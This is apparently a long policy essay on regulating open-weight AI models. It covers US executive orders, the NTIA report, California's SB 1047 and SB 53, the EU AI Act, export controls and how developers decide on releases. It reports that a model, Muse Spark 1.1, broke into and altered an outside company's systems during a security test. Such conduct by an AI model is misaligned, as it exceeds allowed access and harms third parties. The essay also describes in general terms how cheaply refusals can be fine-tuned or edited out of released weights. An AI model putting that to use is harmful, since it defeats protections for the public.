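On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It created the legal category "dual-use foundation model" for models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

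The definition disregarded safeguards in two ways. It covered any model that "could be easily modified to exhibit" the dangerous performance, so a model could qualify without exhibiting it on release day. It also covered a model "even if" its developer supplied it with technical safeguards against misuse. The category therefore included both a model that explained how to make a nerve agent to anyone who asked and one that could explain it but refused.

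The clause on safeguards also covered closed models, and it makes sense even if the thin-layer view is wrong. Users can use prompts to get past a closed model's refusals, and thieves might steal its weights, so a government has reason to ask what the model can do without its safeguards. The wording about easy modification is closer to the thin-layer view, because it reflects the assumption that a small change can expose or create a dangerous ability.

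The order did not ban any release, but it required companies to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until the department wrote more exact criteria, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A company could therefore tell whether it had to report by counting operations, regardless of the order's wording about safeguards.

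President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) later created a category called the "covered frontier model", with a voluntary framework for government access.

### Why the NTIA advised monitoring

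In his order, Biden also named the removal of safeguards as a security risk of publishing weights and asked for a report on what to do about it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, collected 332 public comments and published the report in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

The agency accepted the technical part of the case for restriction. It wrote that people can fine-tune the safeguards out of an open model and share the result, "ultimately limiting the value of mitigation techniques". It acknowledged that users can also bypass a closed model's safeguards, but found that the countermeasures a company can use when it hosts its model don't work reliably once the weights are public.

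Even so, the NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time. Its reasons concerned the later premises of the argument. It assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other technologies, and found that no model of 2024, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It judged the added risk of cyberattacks unclear. A restriction would also slow safety research that depends on open weights, could drive investment abroad, and would leave the risk in place if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

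The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one. The available actions would include a ban on publishing certain weights.

This plan depends on what the agency called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Tests of closed models would give early warning, and the government would use the interval to act. Epoch AI estimated the average interval in early 2026 at four months. California's attempt at a law took more than six months to get from introduction to a final vote. A government would need its powers and thresholds ready before the warning came, and the NTIA admitted that the United States lacked the capacity to monitor or respond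 to many of these risks.

The agency also saw that monitoring might produce evidence too late. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they may not find proof that a model is dangerous until after its release. Testing closed models would help, and the NTIA suggested requiring it where the law allowed. Such tests would help less with a danger that first appeared in an open model or emerged only after outsiders had modified the model.

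### Derivative models in SB 1047

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill that would have made these ideas binding on developers. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, the bill at first required a developer to determine whether it could reasonably exclude a "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. An ability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model.

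The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that passed in August, replaced this determination with a duty of reasonable care. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before releasing one, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain kinds of attack or autonomous crime, or comparably grave harm. The developer could not release the model if it or a "covered model derivative" still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

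The bill required each developer to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", which it defined to include fine-tuning and "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". Testing only the model with its refusals intact would not have met this requirement.

Legislators also had to decide when a modified model became the responsibility of the person who modified it. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, describes an amendment that set the threshold at a quarter of the computing used for the original training. A later version, summarised in an analysis for the California State Assembly, used a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations. The final bill added a second threshold, a fine-tuning cost of more than $10 million. A fine-tuner who exceeded both thresholds became the developer of a new covered model. Anyone who did not exceed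 both had no duties as a developer, and the original developer remained responsible for foreseeing what such people might do.

These limits were very high. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3.1, then the most powerful open model, so a fine-tuner would have needed almost four-fifths as much computing to take over responsibility. Lermen and colleagues had removed Llama 2's refusals for less than $200, which is less than one fifty-thousandth of the bill's cost limit.

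Under the final wording, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, while a copy changed in any other way was a derivative at any cost. Read literally, the term included a model whose refusals someone had deleted by editing the weights directly, but excluded one whose refusals someone had trained away for $200. This was probably a drafting error, because the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* from the bill's supporters describes a derivative as any copy or modified version. The testing duty did not have this gap, since "post-training modifications" included fine-tuning at any cost.

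### Who answers for a stranger's changes

Opponents objected that no developer can answer for what strangers do to a published model. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill would make the original developer liable for downstream misuse, and that developers would respond by no longer publishing models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She cited the NTIA's advice against restrictions, issued a week earlier. Signatories of the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) called an earlier version of the bill "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". Signatories of a letter published by Mozilla (2024) accepted that responsibility for safety is shared, but asked legislators to divide it in a tailored and proportionate way.

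Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, went further and claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. The final bill doesn't support this reading. Its main duties applied to developers, and a person became a developer only by training a covered model or by fine-tuning one above the limits. A start-up that adapted a published model to answer customers' emails would not have had these duties.

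The more serious version of the objection rests on the thin-layer view. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out in July 2024 that Meta probably can't stop others from removing its models' refusals through fine-tuning. If Meta also had to vouch for the modified versions, it might have to keep the weights private to comply. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, told the newsletter that if the bill stopped Meta's models, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped."

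Wiener rejected the claim of a hidden ban. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a letter to two investment firms, he wrote that the shutdown requirement covered only the copies a developer controlled, and that amendments had made this explicit. Developers could already be sued for negligence if a model contributed to harm. In *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, Wu reported that Wiener had promised developers would not be liable for models that others had substantially fine-tuned. The campaign's *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* added that a developer could publish any covered model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it lacked the specified dangerous abilities.

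The sponsors also relied on two limits to liability. The bill required developers to take reasonable care, meaning the care a sensible person would take in the same position, but not to guarantee safety. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's release had not caused or materially enabled. Supporters expected judges to ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the model.

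These replies answered the objections about shutting models down and heavy fine-tuning, but they did not help a developer whose model had dangerous abilities and only refusals to contain them. By 2024, several teams had published evidence that such refusals were cheap to remove, so a developer could hardly have called the removal unforeseeable. A court might well have found that relying on refusals alone was not reasonable care. The bill would probably have acted as a ban on openly releasing such a model, as its critics feared. A developer whose model stayed harmless after determined attempts to modify it could have published the weights, as Wiener maintained.

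Whether this would have been a good rule depends on how courts would have weighed a model's benefits. Understanding AI noted that the bill left it unclear whether a developer could excuse a model's use in a cyberattack by pointing to its value for defence. Cautious company lawyers would probably have advised against release in doubtful cases, so the bill might have kept some models from being released even though their benefits outweighed their risks and judges would eventually have allowed them.

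Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he focused on the size threshold and said little about open models. He argued that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### What SB 53 kept

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, protection for employees who report dangers, the reporting of serious incidents to the state, and plans for a public computing cluster. Large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

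The law dropped the rules on derivative models, along with the shutdown requirement, the yearly outside audits and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer must describe its approach to risk in a framework, but the law does not require it to test a version with the refusals removed. The framework must also explain how the developer protects its unreleased weights from theft and tampering, a requirement that no longer applies once it publishes them.

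SB 53 counts a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the original run, toward the total number of operations. The law does not cover outsiders who modify someone else's model, because a person counts as a frontier developer only if they have used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 operations themselves. Someone who downloads a covered model and removes its refusals therefore has no duties under the law. The original developer has no specific duty to plan for such changes, though many would address them in their frameworks.

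### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025. Providers, the Act's term for those who develop a model and put it on the market, must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

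Open models are exempt from the first two of these duties if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely and the weights and basic facts about the design are public. The reasoning is that an open release already gives outsiders much of the information the documents would contain. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires large users to negotiate separately. Kimi K3's licence would probably fail this test because of its special terms for large companies.

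The exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk, though the provider can contest it. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The largest Llama 3.1 model exceeded this threshold but was well below the American and Californian threshold of 10^26.

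The Act's preamble, which guides its interpretation, lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the features that affect systemic risk. It also states that measures to bring a model into line with the Act may be harder to carry out once the developer has published it. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more specific advice. Companies that sign it agree to use safeguards that can withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, and to take into account how they release a model. A developer that released open weights and relied only on refusals would struggle to show that it had met this standard. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs.

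European officials also had to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. If every modification counted, a school that fine-tuned a model on its own lessons would have to write a copyright policy. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of one-third of the computing used to train the original model. Someone whose modification uses more than that becomes the provider of a new model, with documentation duties limited to the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the heavier duties for such models. If the modifier can't find out how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach these thresholds at first.

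In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments were mainly meant to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions. They did not change the open-source exemption or the 10^25 presumption.

### The arithmetic of a small modification

A standard estimate shows how far below these limits the removal of refusals falls. Training a language model takes roughly

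*C* ≈ 6*ND*

operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how each weight should change.

Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 2 trillion tokens:

*C* ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations

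A third of that, the European limit for a modifier, is 2.8 × 10^23. Now suppose someone fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals:

*C* ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 operations

This is about 67,000 times less than the limit and about 8,000 times less than even the lowest fallback limit, a third of 10^23. The 10 million tokens assumed here is a generous allowance. Yang and colleagues removed refusals with 100 examples, which would total 100,000 tokens for one pass if each example were a thousand tokens long. Deleting the refusal direction from a model's weights involves no training, so it uses no training compute.

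The result doesn't depend on the size of the model because *N* appears in both calculations and cancels out. A modifier reaches the European limit only by training on a third as many tokens as the original developer did, or about 670 billion for Llama 2. The limit rises as developers pretrain on more text, but there is no sign that the number of examples needed to remove refusals is rising in proportion. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the same 10 million tokens would be about one 500,000th of the limit.

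Compute thresholds work better for the purpose lawmakers chose them for, which is deciding when to test a model. In the Senate committee's analysis, Wiener argued that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing used to train it, so a very large training run is a good reason to start testing. The same reasoning supports a threshold for those who modify existing models. A company that trains an existing model on another 670 billion tokens of science and code may well give it new abilities that the original developer's tests could not have detected.

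Training compute predicts a model's ability only loosely, however. The NTIA called operation counts "rough estimates" that are useful only for a first selection. It warned that Meta's Llama 3 8B beat Llama 2 70B on several tests although it was too small to meet the 2023 order's definition. That example counts more against the order's minimum number of parameters than against compute, because Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the same formula took 7.2 × 10^23 operations, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B. But developers get more capability from each operation as methods improve, so a fixed compute threshold gradually lets more capable models through.

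A limit based on compute can also miss training that restores specific dangerous knowledge. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built withstood up to 300 million tokens of training on biological threats. Training Llama 2 70B on that much text would take about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, or about 1/2,200 of the European limit. A modifier could therefore put considerable effort into one dangerous subject without becoming a provider.

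Lowering the limit would not fix this. A limit low enough to cover a person who removes refusals with 10 million tokens would also cover a hospital that fine-tunes the same model on 10 million tokens of medical notes. The two use the same number of operations and differ only in their data and the resulting behaviour.

A law can still deal with cheap modifications by requiring the original developer to test for them before release. SB 1047 would have required this explicitly, and the European rules push developers of systemic-risk models in the same direction. The developer has the skill and money to do the testing, and until release it can still decide to keep the weights private.

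Legislators could also base a modifier's duties on what the modification does, for example by regulating anyone who publishes a highly capable model with its safeguards removed. They could not enforce such a rule against people who keep their copies private, but it might reduce public sharing somewhat, because a few accounts supply most of the uncensored models that people download. The rule would also affect researchers who study how safeguards fail and writers who want a less prudish model, so it would need exceptions for them or a narrow focus on models with dangerous abilities.

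## Controls on weights and on chips

If a model's safeguards don't survive release, a government that fears what the model can do has to act before then. It can control the weights while the developer still has the only copies, or control the chips needed to train the model. Both kinds of control can also help keep the United States ahead of China. Most American measures since 2025 don't depend on the thin-layer view, because they would make just as much sense if nobody could remove a model's refusals.

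### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for exports of certain advanced chips to any country. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the rule also contained the first export controls on the weights of AI models. The bureau justified the rule mainly by the danger of misuse, as it expected better models to help malicious actors develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and conduct mass surveillance.

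The control on weights applied only to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains, American and some allied companies could still export these weights, except to countries under an arms embargo, such as China. Models with published weights were exempt whatever their size, as were closed models less powerful than the best open one.

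The thin-layer view supports guarding a closed model's weights, but not the exemption for published ones. An American company would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to a customer in China, but it could have posted the same weights online for everyone, including that customer. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the website LessWrong, criticises the rule for leaving most open AI development outside the controls.

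Practical reasons supported the exemption. American export rules generally don't cover information that is already public, and the researcher Lennart Heim pointed out on the Lawfare podcast that no public model had yet passed the threshold. The exemption therefore had little effect in January 2025. Over time it would also have weakened the controls on closed models, because every stronger open release would have raised the level below which companies could export closed weights without a licence. Today that level would depend on Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a Chinese company would in effect be deciding which American weights needed a licence.

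The Trump administration withdrew the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Officials objected in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. None of these objections concerned safeguards or open models. On the same day, the bureau warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips and about letting American chips train or run Chinese models. Officials dropped the control on weights while tightening those on chips, and described the goal as keeping the technology from "our adversaries".

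### The AI Action Plan

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, encourages American companies to release open models, leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer, and proposes easier access to computing power for start-ups and universities. Özcan and colleagues note that Washington now sees advanced open models as having geostrategic value. According to the plan, open models could become global standards in business and research, so it matters whose they are. The plan also calls for stricter enforcement of the controls on chips.

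Restricting chips while encouraging the publication of models trained on them would be odd if the main concern were misuse. The combination makes more sense as a policy towards China, because other countries would adopt American models while Chinese developers lacked the chips to compete. Even so, the two halves conflict somewhat, because a rival that can't buy the chips can still download a model trained on them. In *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of its 2024 report, NTIA warned that rival countries could use American open models to improve their military and intelligence capabilities, perhaps substantially. This matters less now that the strongest open models are Chinese.

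### Access and testing before release

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of advanced models. It allows the government to access certain models in the 30 days before their release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power against Anthropic. It told the company to deny all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026), Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The administration lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains that the department acted through an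 "is informed" letter, which it uses to tell one company that it needs a licence. It is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

The dispute could end this way only because the models were closed and Anthropic could still withdraw and change them.

On August 4, the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for voluntary testing. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework, who said it would concentrate on the best closed American models and leave out open ones. Xinhua reported that companies would submit closed models with the most advanced cyber abilities, and that the government might later also review open models if they made a breakthrough. According to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess,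 2026), the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so these details come from anonymous accounts.

The Trump administration has been stricter with closed models than with open-weight ones. In July it began choosing which companies could use the newest closed models, according to a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), though a White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The thin-layer view would suggest being stricter with open-weight models, because tests before release matter most when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.

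One reason for the exemption is that open models are weaker. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the top American models, and the British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July support this. But a framework that covered only models above a certain level of ability would leave out weaker ones anyway, so a separate exemption for open models makes a difference only when one is strong enough to need testing.

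Commercial and national interests also help explain why the framework exempts open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which had been fighting possible restrictions on Chinese open models. Brookings' *Why Open-Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* argues that the greatest threat to American AI leadership would be new policies that hold back domestic open models. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to excuse them from safety reviews. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems and altered them. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, so the framework would apparently exempt it.

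People also argue that testing open models is pointless because anyone can remove the guardrails afterwards. MacCarthy replies that closed models can lose their guardrails too, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to exclude models from testing. This reply is rather weak, because hosted models have other safeguards. A better answer is that testers can remove the guardrails before testing. CAISI has already examined what models can do without their safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. But the government has no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions.

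### Restrictions on Chinese open models

Besides the trade blacklist and the liability rules for hosting companies, officials considered discouraging the use of Chinese models with government purchasing limits and security warnings, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays Axios' reporting.

Putting a developer on the blacklist, called the Entity List, might have had little effect on models that were already public. Z.ai is on the list under its other name, Zhipu, but Hugging Face could still use the company's GLM-5.2 during the July attack. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), by mid-October the government had added no Chinese developer to the list over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on the practice. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)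 reported that Congress was considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a joint investigation. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports that they opened it in April, a week after the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation. The committees' chairmen use the thin-layer argument explicitly, writing that people can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model "for a few thousand dollars in compute". They also write that an American developer had found the model about as good at building complete cyber exploits as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

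Most of the report's findings, however, are about American dependence on China. The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to pay $5 billion to replace. They also object to distillation, state subsidies, and behaviour in Chinese models that ordinary tests may miss. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

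These measures would reduce dependence but do little about removable safeguards. Users could remove the safeguards from an American open model as easily as from a Chinese one, and criminals don't follow procurement rules. The chairmen describe an attacker who broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. No rule for American contractors would have prevented that. The chairmen's proposals to share information about threats and strengthen defences are more relevant to such attacks.

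### Amodei's three proposals

In his July post, Amodei distinguishes rivalry from misuse more clearly than the government usually does. His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He writes that whether the weights are open is "irrelevant" to this threat, because the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. His secondary fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will be badly aligned. He thinks open weights may add to the risk only in this second case.

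Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling, mainly to keep China from overtaking it in AI. He argues that more computing power produces stronger models and that China can make only a limited number of chips, so it can't take the lead without American ones. He says the controls would help only indirectly against misuse, by slowing the training of models outside the reach of American law.

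Critics doubt that chip controls work. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and designs. The controls seem to have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open models. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, concludes that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls that miss their aims and cause serious unintended harm.

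These criticisms weaken the case for chip controls as protection against misuse more than the case for them as a way to stay ahead. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by about three months in early December, which is consistent with Amodei's claim that China can't overtake the United States. The gap might have been smaller without the controls. But an attacker doesn't need the best model. If a published model can do what closed models could do three months earlier, the controls have delayed misuse by about three months.

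Amodei's proposal on distillation is meant to close a gap in the chip controls. He writes that training on another model's outputs takes much less computing than starting from scratch, and can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier. The House committees report that Chinese developers collected these outputs through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, which makes the practice hard to stop. Anthropic has also tried technical defences. According to Zhou, in October it stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning. Amodei is again concerned mostly with rivalry, and calls the openness of the resulting weights "far less relevant" than the support of an authoritarian state. But less distillation would probably also weaken Chinese open models, leaving attackers with less capable tools.

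Of the proposals, mandatory testing responds most directly to weak safeguards. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, and weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, because AI-designed biological weapons would threaten China too.

He leaves open what should happen when a model fails. MacCarthy thinks that reviews will be ineffective unless the government bans dangerous models that fail them. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay from July 2026, argues for a much stricter standard for government bans, under which a government could block a release only if product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. Its author would require extraordinary evidence, but accepts that the strongest argument for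 restriction is that publication cannot be reversed. This standard may be hard to meet because, as the NTIA recognized, such evidence may emerge only after release.

### Controls after publication

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published in Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work once developers have lost control of published weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". Chips are an obvious candidate because they are physical objects and, as Janet Egan said on the Lawfare podcast, come from a very narrow supply chain. Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have historically been far less successful than controls on physical goods.

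Requiring an export licence would be especially awkward for open weights. As an essay in Just Security points out, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the model, which would destroy open access. For an American developer, the requirement would therefore amount to a ban on publishing the weights. It would also do little about misuse inside the United States. A different Lawfare essay rejects the broader idea that the United States can secure most of AI's economic benefits by keeping its best models from rivals.

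In November, *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asked what a ban on open models would look like and whether a government could implement one. MacCarthy answers that people usually get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He expects a ban to drive the model underground, where ordinary companies and users would avoid it. He compares a ban to laws against guns and child sexual abuse images, which governments enforce even though some criminals ignore them.

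MacCarthy quotes an opposing view from the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights spread around the world within minutes and a ban would stop only legitimate American users. MacCarthy and Peng are both partly right. Few people would look for an illegal file of more than a terabyte, but determined attackers could still share copies, as people did with LLaMA, and run them on rented general-purpose servers. A ban would prevent much casual misuse but much less planned crime. It would work best on an American model that had not yet been published, and worst on a foreign model that people had been downloading for months.

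MacCarthy acknowledges that American law can't easily reach companies and data centres abroad. He proposes cooperating with China on narrow, shared dangers. To give China a reason to cooperate, he would allow models onto the American market only if they complied with safety rules. He thinks the August exemption gave up this leverage.

### Whether weights are speech

A law that required permission to publish weights could also violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but advises the government to include First Amendment protections in any licensing system.

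The closest precedent is the dispute over the American government's restrictions on exporting encryption software in the 1990s. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because, although researchers publish and study them, nobody can read a trillion numbers the way a programmer reads code. Even if courts treated weights as speech, the government could still restrict some of them, since the same court recognised that national security can outweigh the interest in protected speech.

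Older cases indicate what the protections might be. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film licensing case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a judge. For weights, this could mean a fixed period for testing, after which the developer could publish unless the government convinced a court that the model was dangerous. Evidence of what the model could do without its refusals would probably persuade the court more than the number of operations used in training or the developer's nationality.

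## How developers decide whether to release weights

No American law yet determines which models a company may publish, so developers mostly decide for themselves. Users can strip the refusals from a published model, and developers have drawn very different conclusions from this. In 2023, Meta published Llama 2 without discussing what hostile fine-tuning could do to it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI removed the refusals from a copy to find out how dangerous the model could become. Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed. All three companies also had commercial reasons for their choices, and their documents rarely show which reasons mattered most.

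### Llama 2

In July 2023, Meta published Llama 2 in two versions, a chat model with safety training and a base model without it. Lermen and colleagues, who removed the chat model's refusals that autumn, criticised Meta's testing in a post about their work, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023). They wrote that Meta had described its safety training and red-teaming but ignored "the basic threat model of adversarial fine-tuning". They also worried that hackers might find it easier to adapt Code Llama, a programming model Meta had just published. They accepted that open weights make some safety research possible, but thought the harm from future releases would outweigh this benefit. They argued that developers who can't limit a model's behaviour need to limit its distribution.

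The criticism was fair, but the chat model's refusals mattered less than it suggests because Meta had also released the base model. Lermen and colleagues noted that others had already published uncensored versions of Llama 2, most of them made from the base model. Their makers had fine-tuned it to follow instructions using data without refusals, so they had no safety training to undo, and even permanent refusals in the chat model would not have stopped them. Meta can't have been relying on refusals to stop determined users, whatever it believed about how easily they could be removed, because the base model had none.

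A better test would have measured how much harm a skilled person could do with either version. Llama 2 would probably have passed, since models of that period gave little help with the worst kinds of attack.

Meta had a clear commercial reason to release Llama's weights. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that doing so "doesn't undercut our revenue", because Meta earns its money from advertising and not from access to models (*Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*). According to Fortune (2026), the Llama models also gave Meta influence over the industry, while its rivals earned more from selling access. The thin-layer view seems to have played no part in the decision. If Meta had taken that view seriously, it would at least have had to explain why a model without refusals was safe to publish.

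### Meta's return to open weights

Meta has since set rules for such decisions in its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in early 2025, which defines thresholds for catastrophic risks. Under the framework, Meta would not release a model it rated as high-risk until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. How strict this rule is for an open model depends on which safeguards count. If training a model to refuse harmful requests counts, a developer can meet the requirement with a safeguard that a user can remove in an afternoon.

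In April 2026, Meta announced its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The framework is a more rigorous replacement for Meta's earlier one and covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI.

Between the two frameworks, Meta became less committed to openness. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. Meta's executives also felt that the company was falling behind, and in June it had invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Spending this much on models gave Meta more reason to charge for them. Zuckerberg may have been sincere about safety, but he started to stress it just as giving models away was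 becoming more expensive.

In August 2026, Zuckerberg changed emphasis again, arguing in an essay for distributing advanced AI widely instead of leaving it to a few companies or governments, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*. Meta also promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark, one of its more advanced models. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which wants governments to pause advanced AI development, asked in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) why Meta thought anyone could control something so much smarter than people. His objection applies to closed superintelligence too. Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that in September Meta would not say whether it would release the weights of the newer Muse Spark 1.3.

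The promised model came out on October 15, with 816 billion parameters. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says that it gave the model additional safety post-training because of the risks of open weights, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's framework. According to the model card, quoted in Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), this training was meant to make the model more robust against misuse when it runs without outside guardrails.

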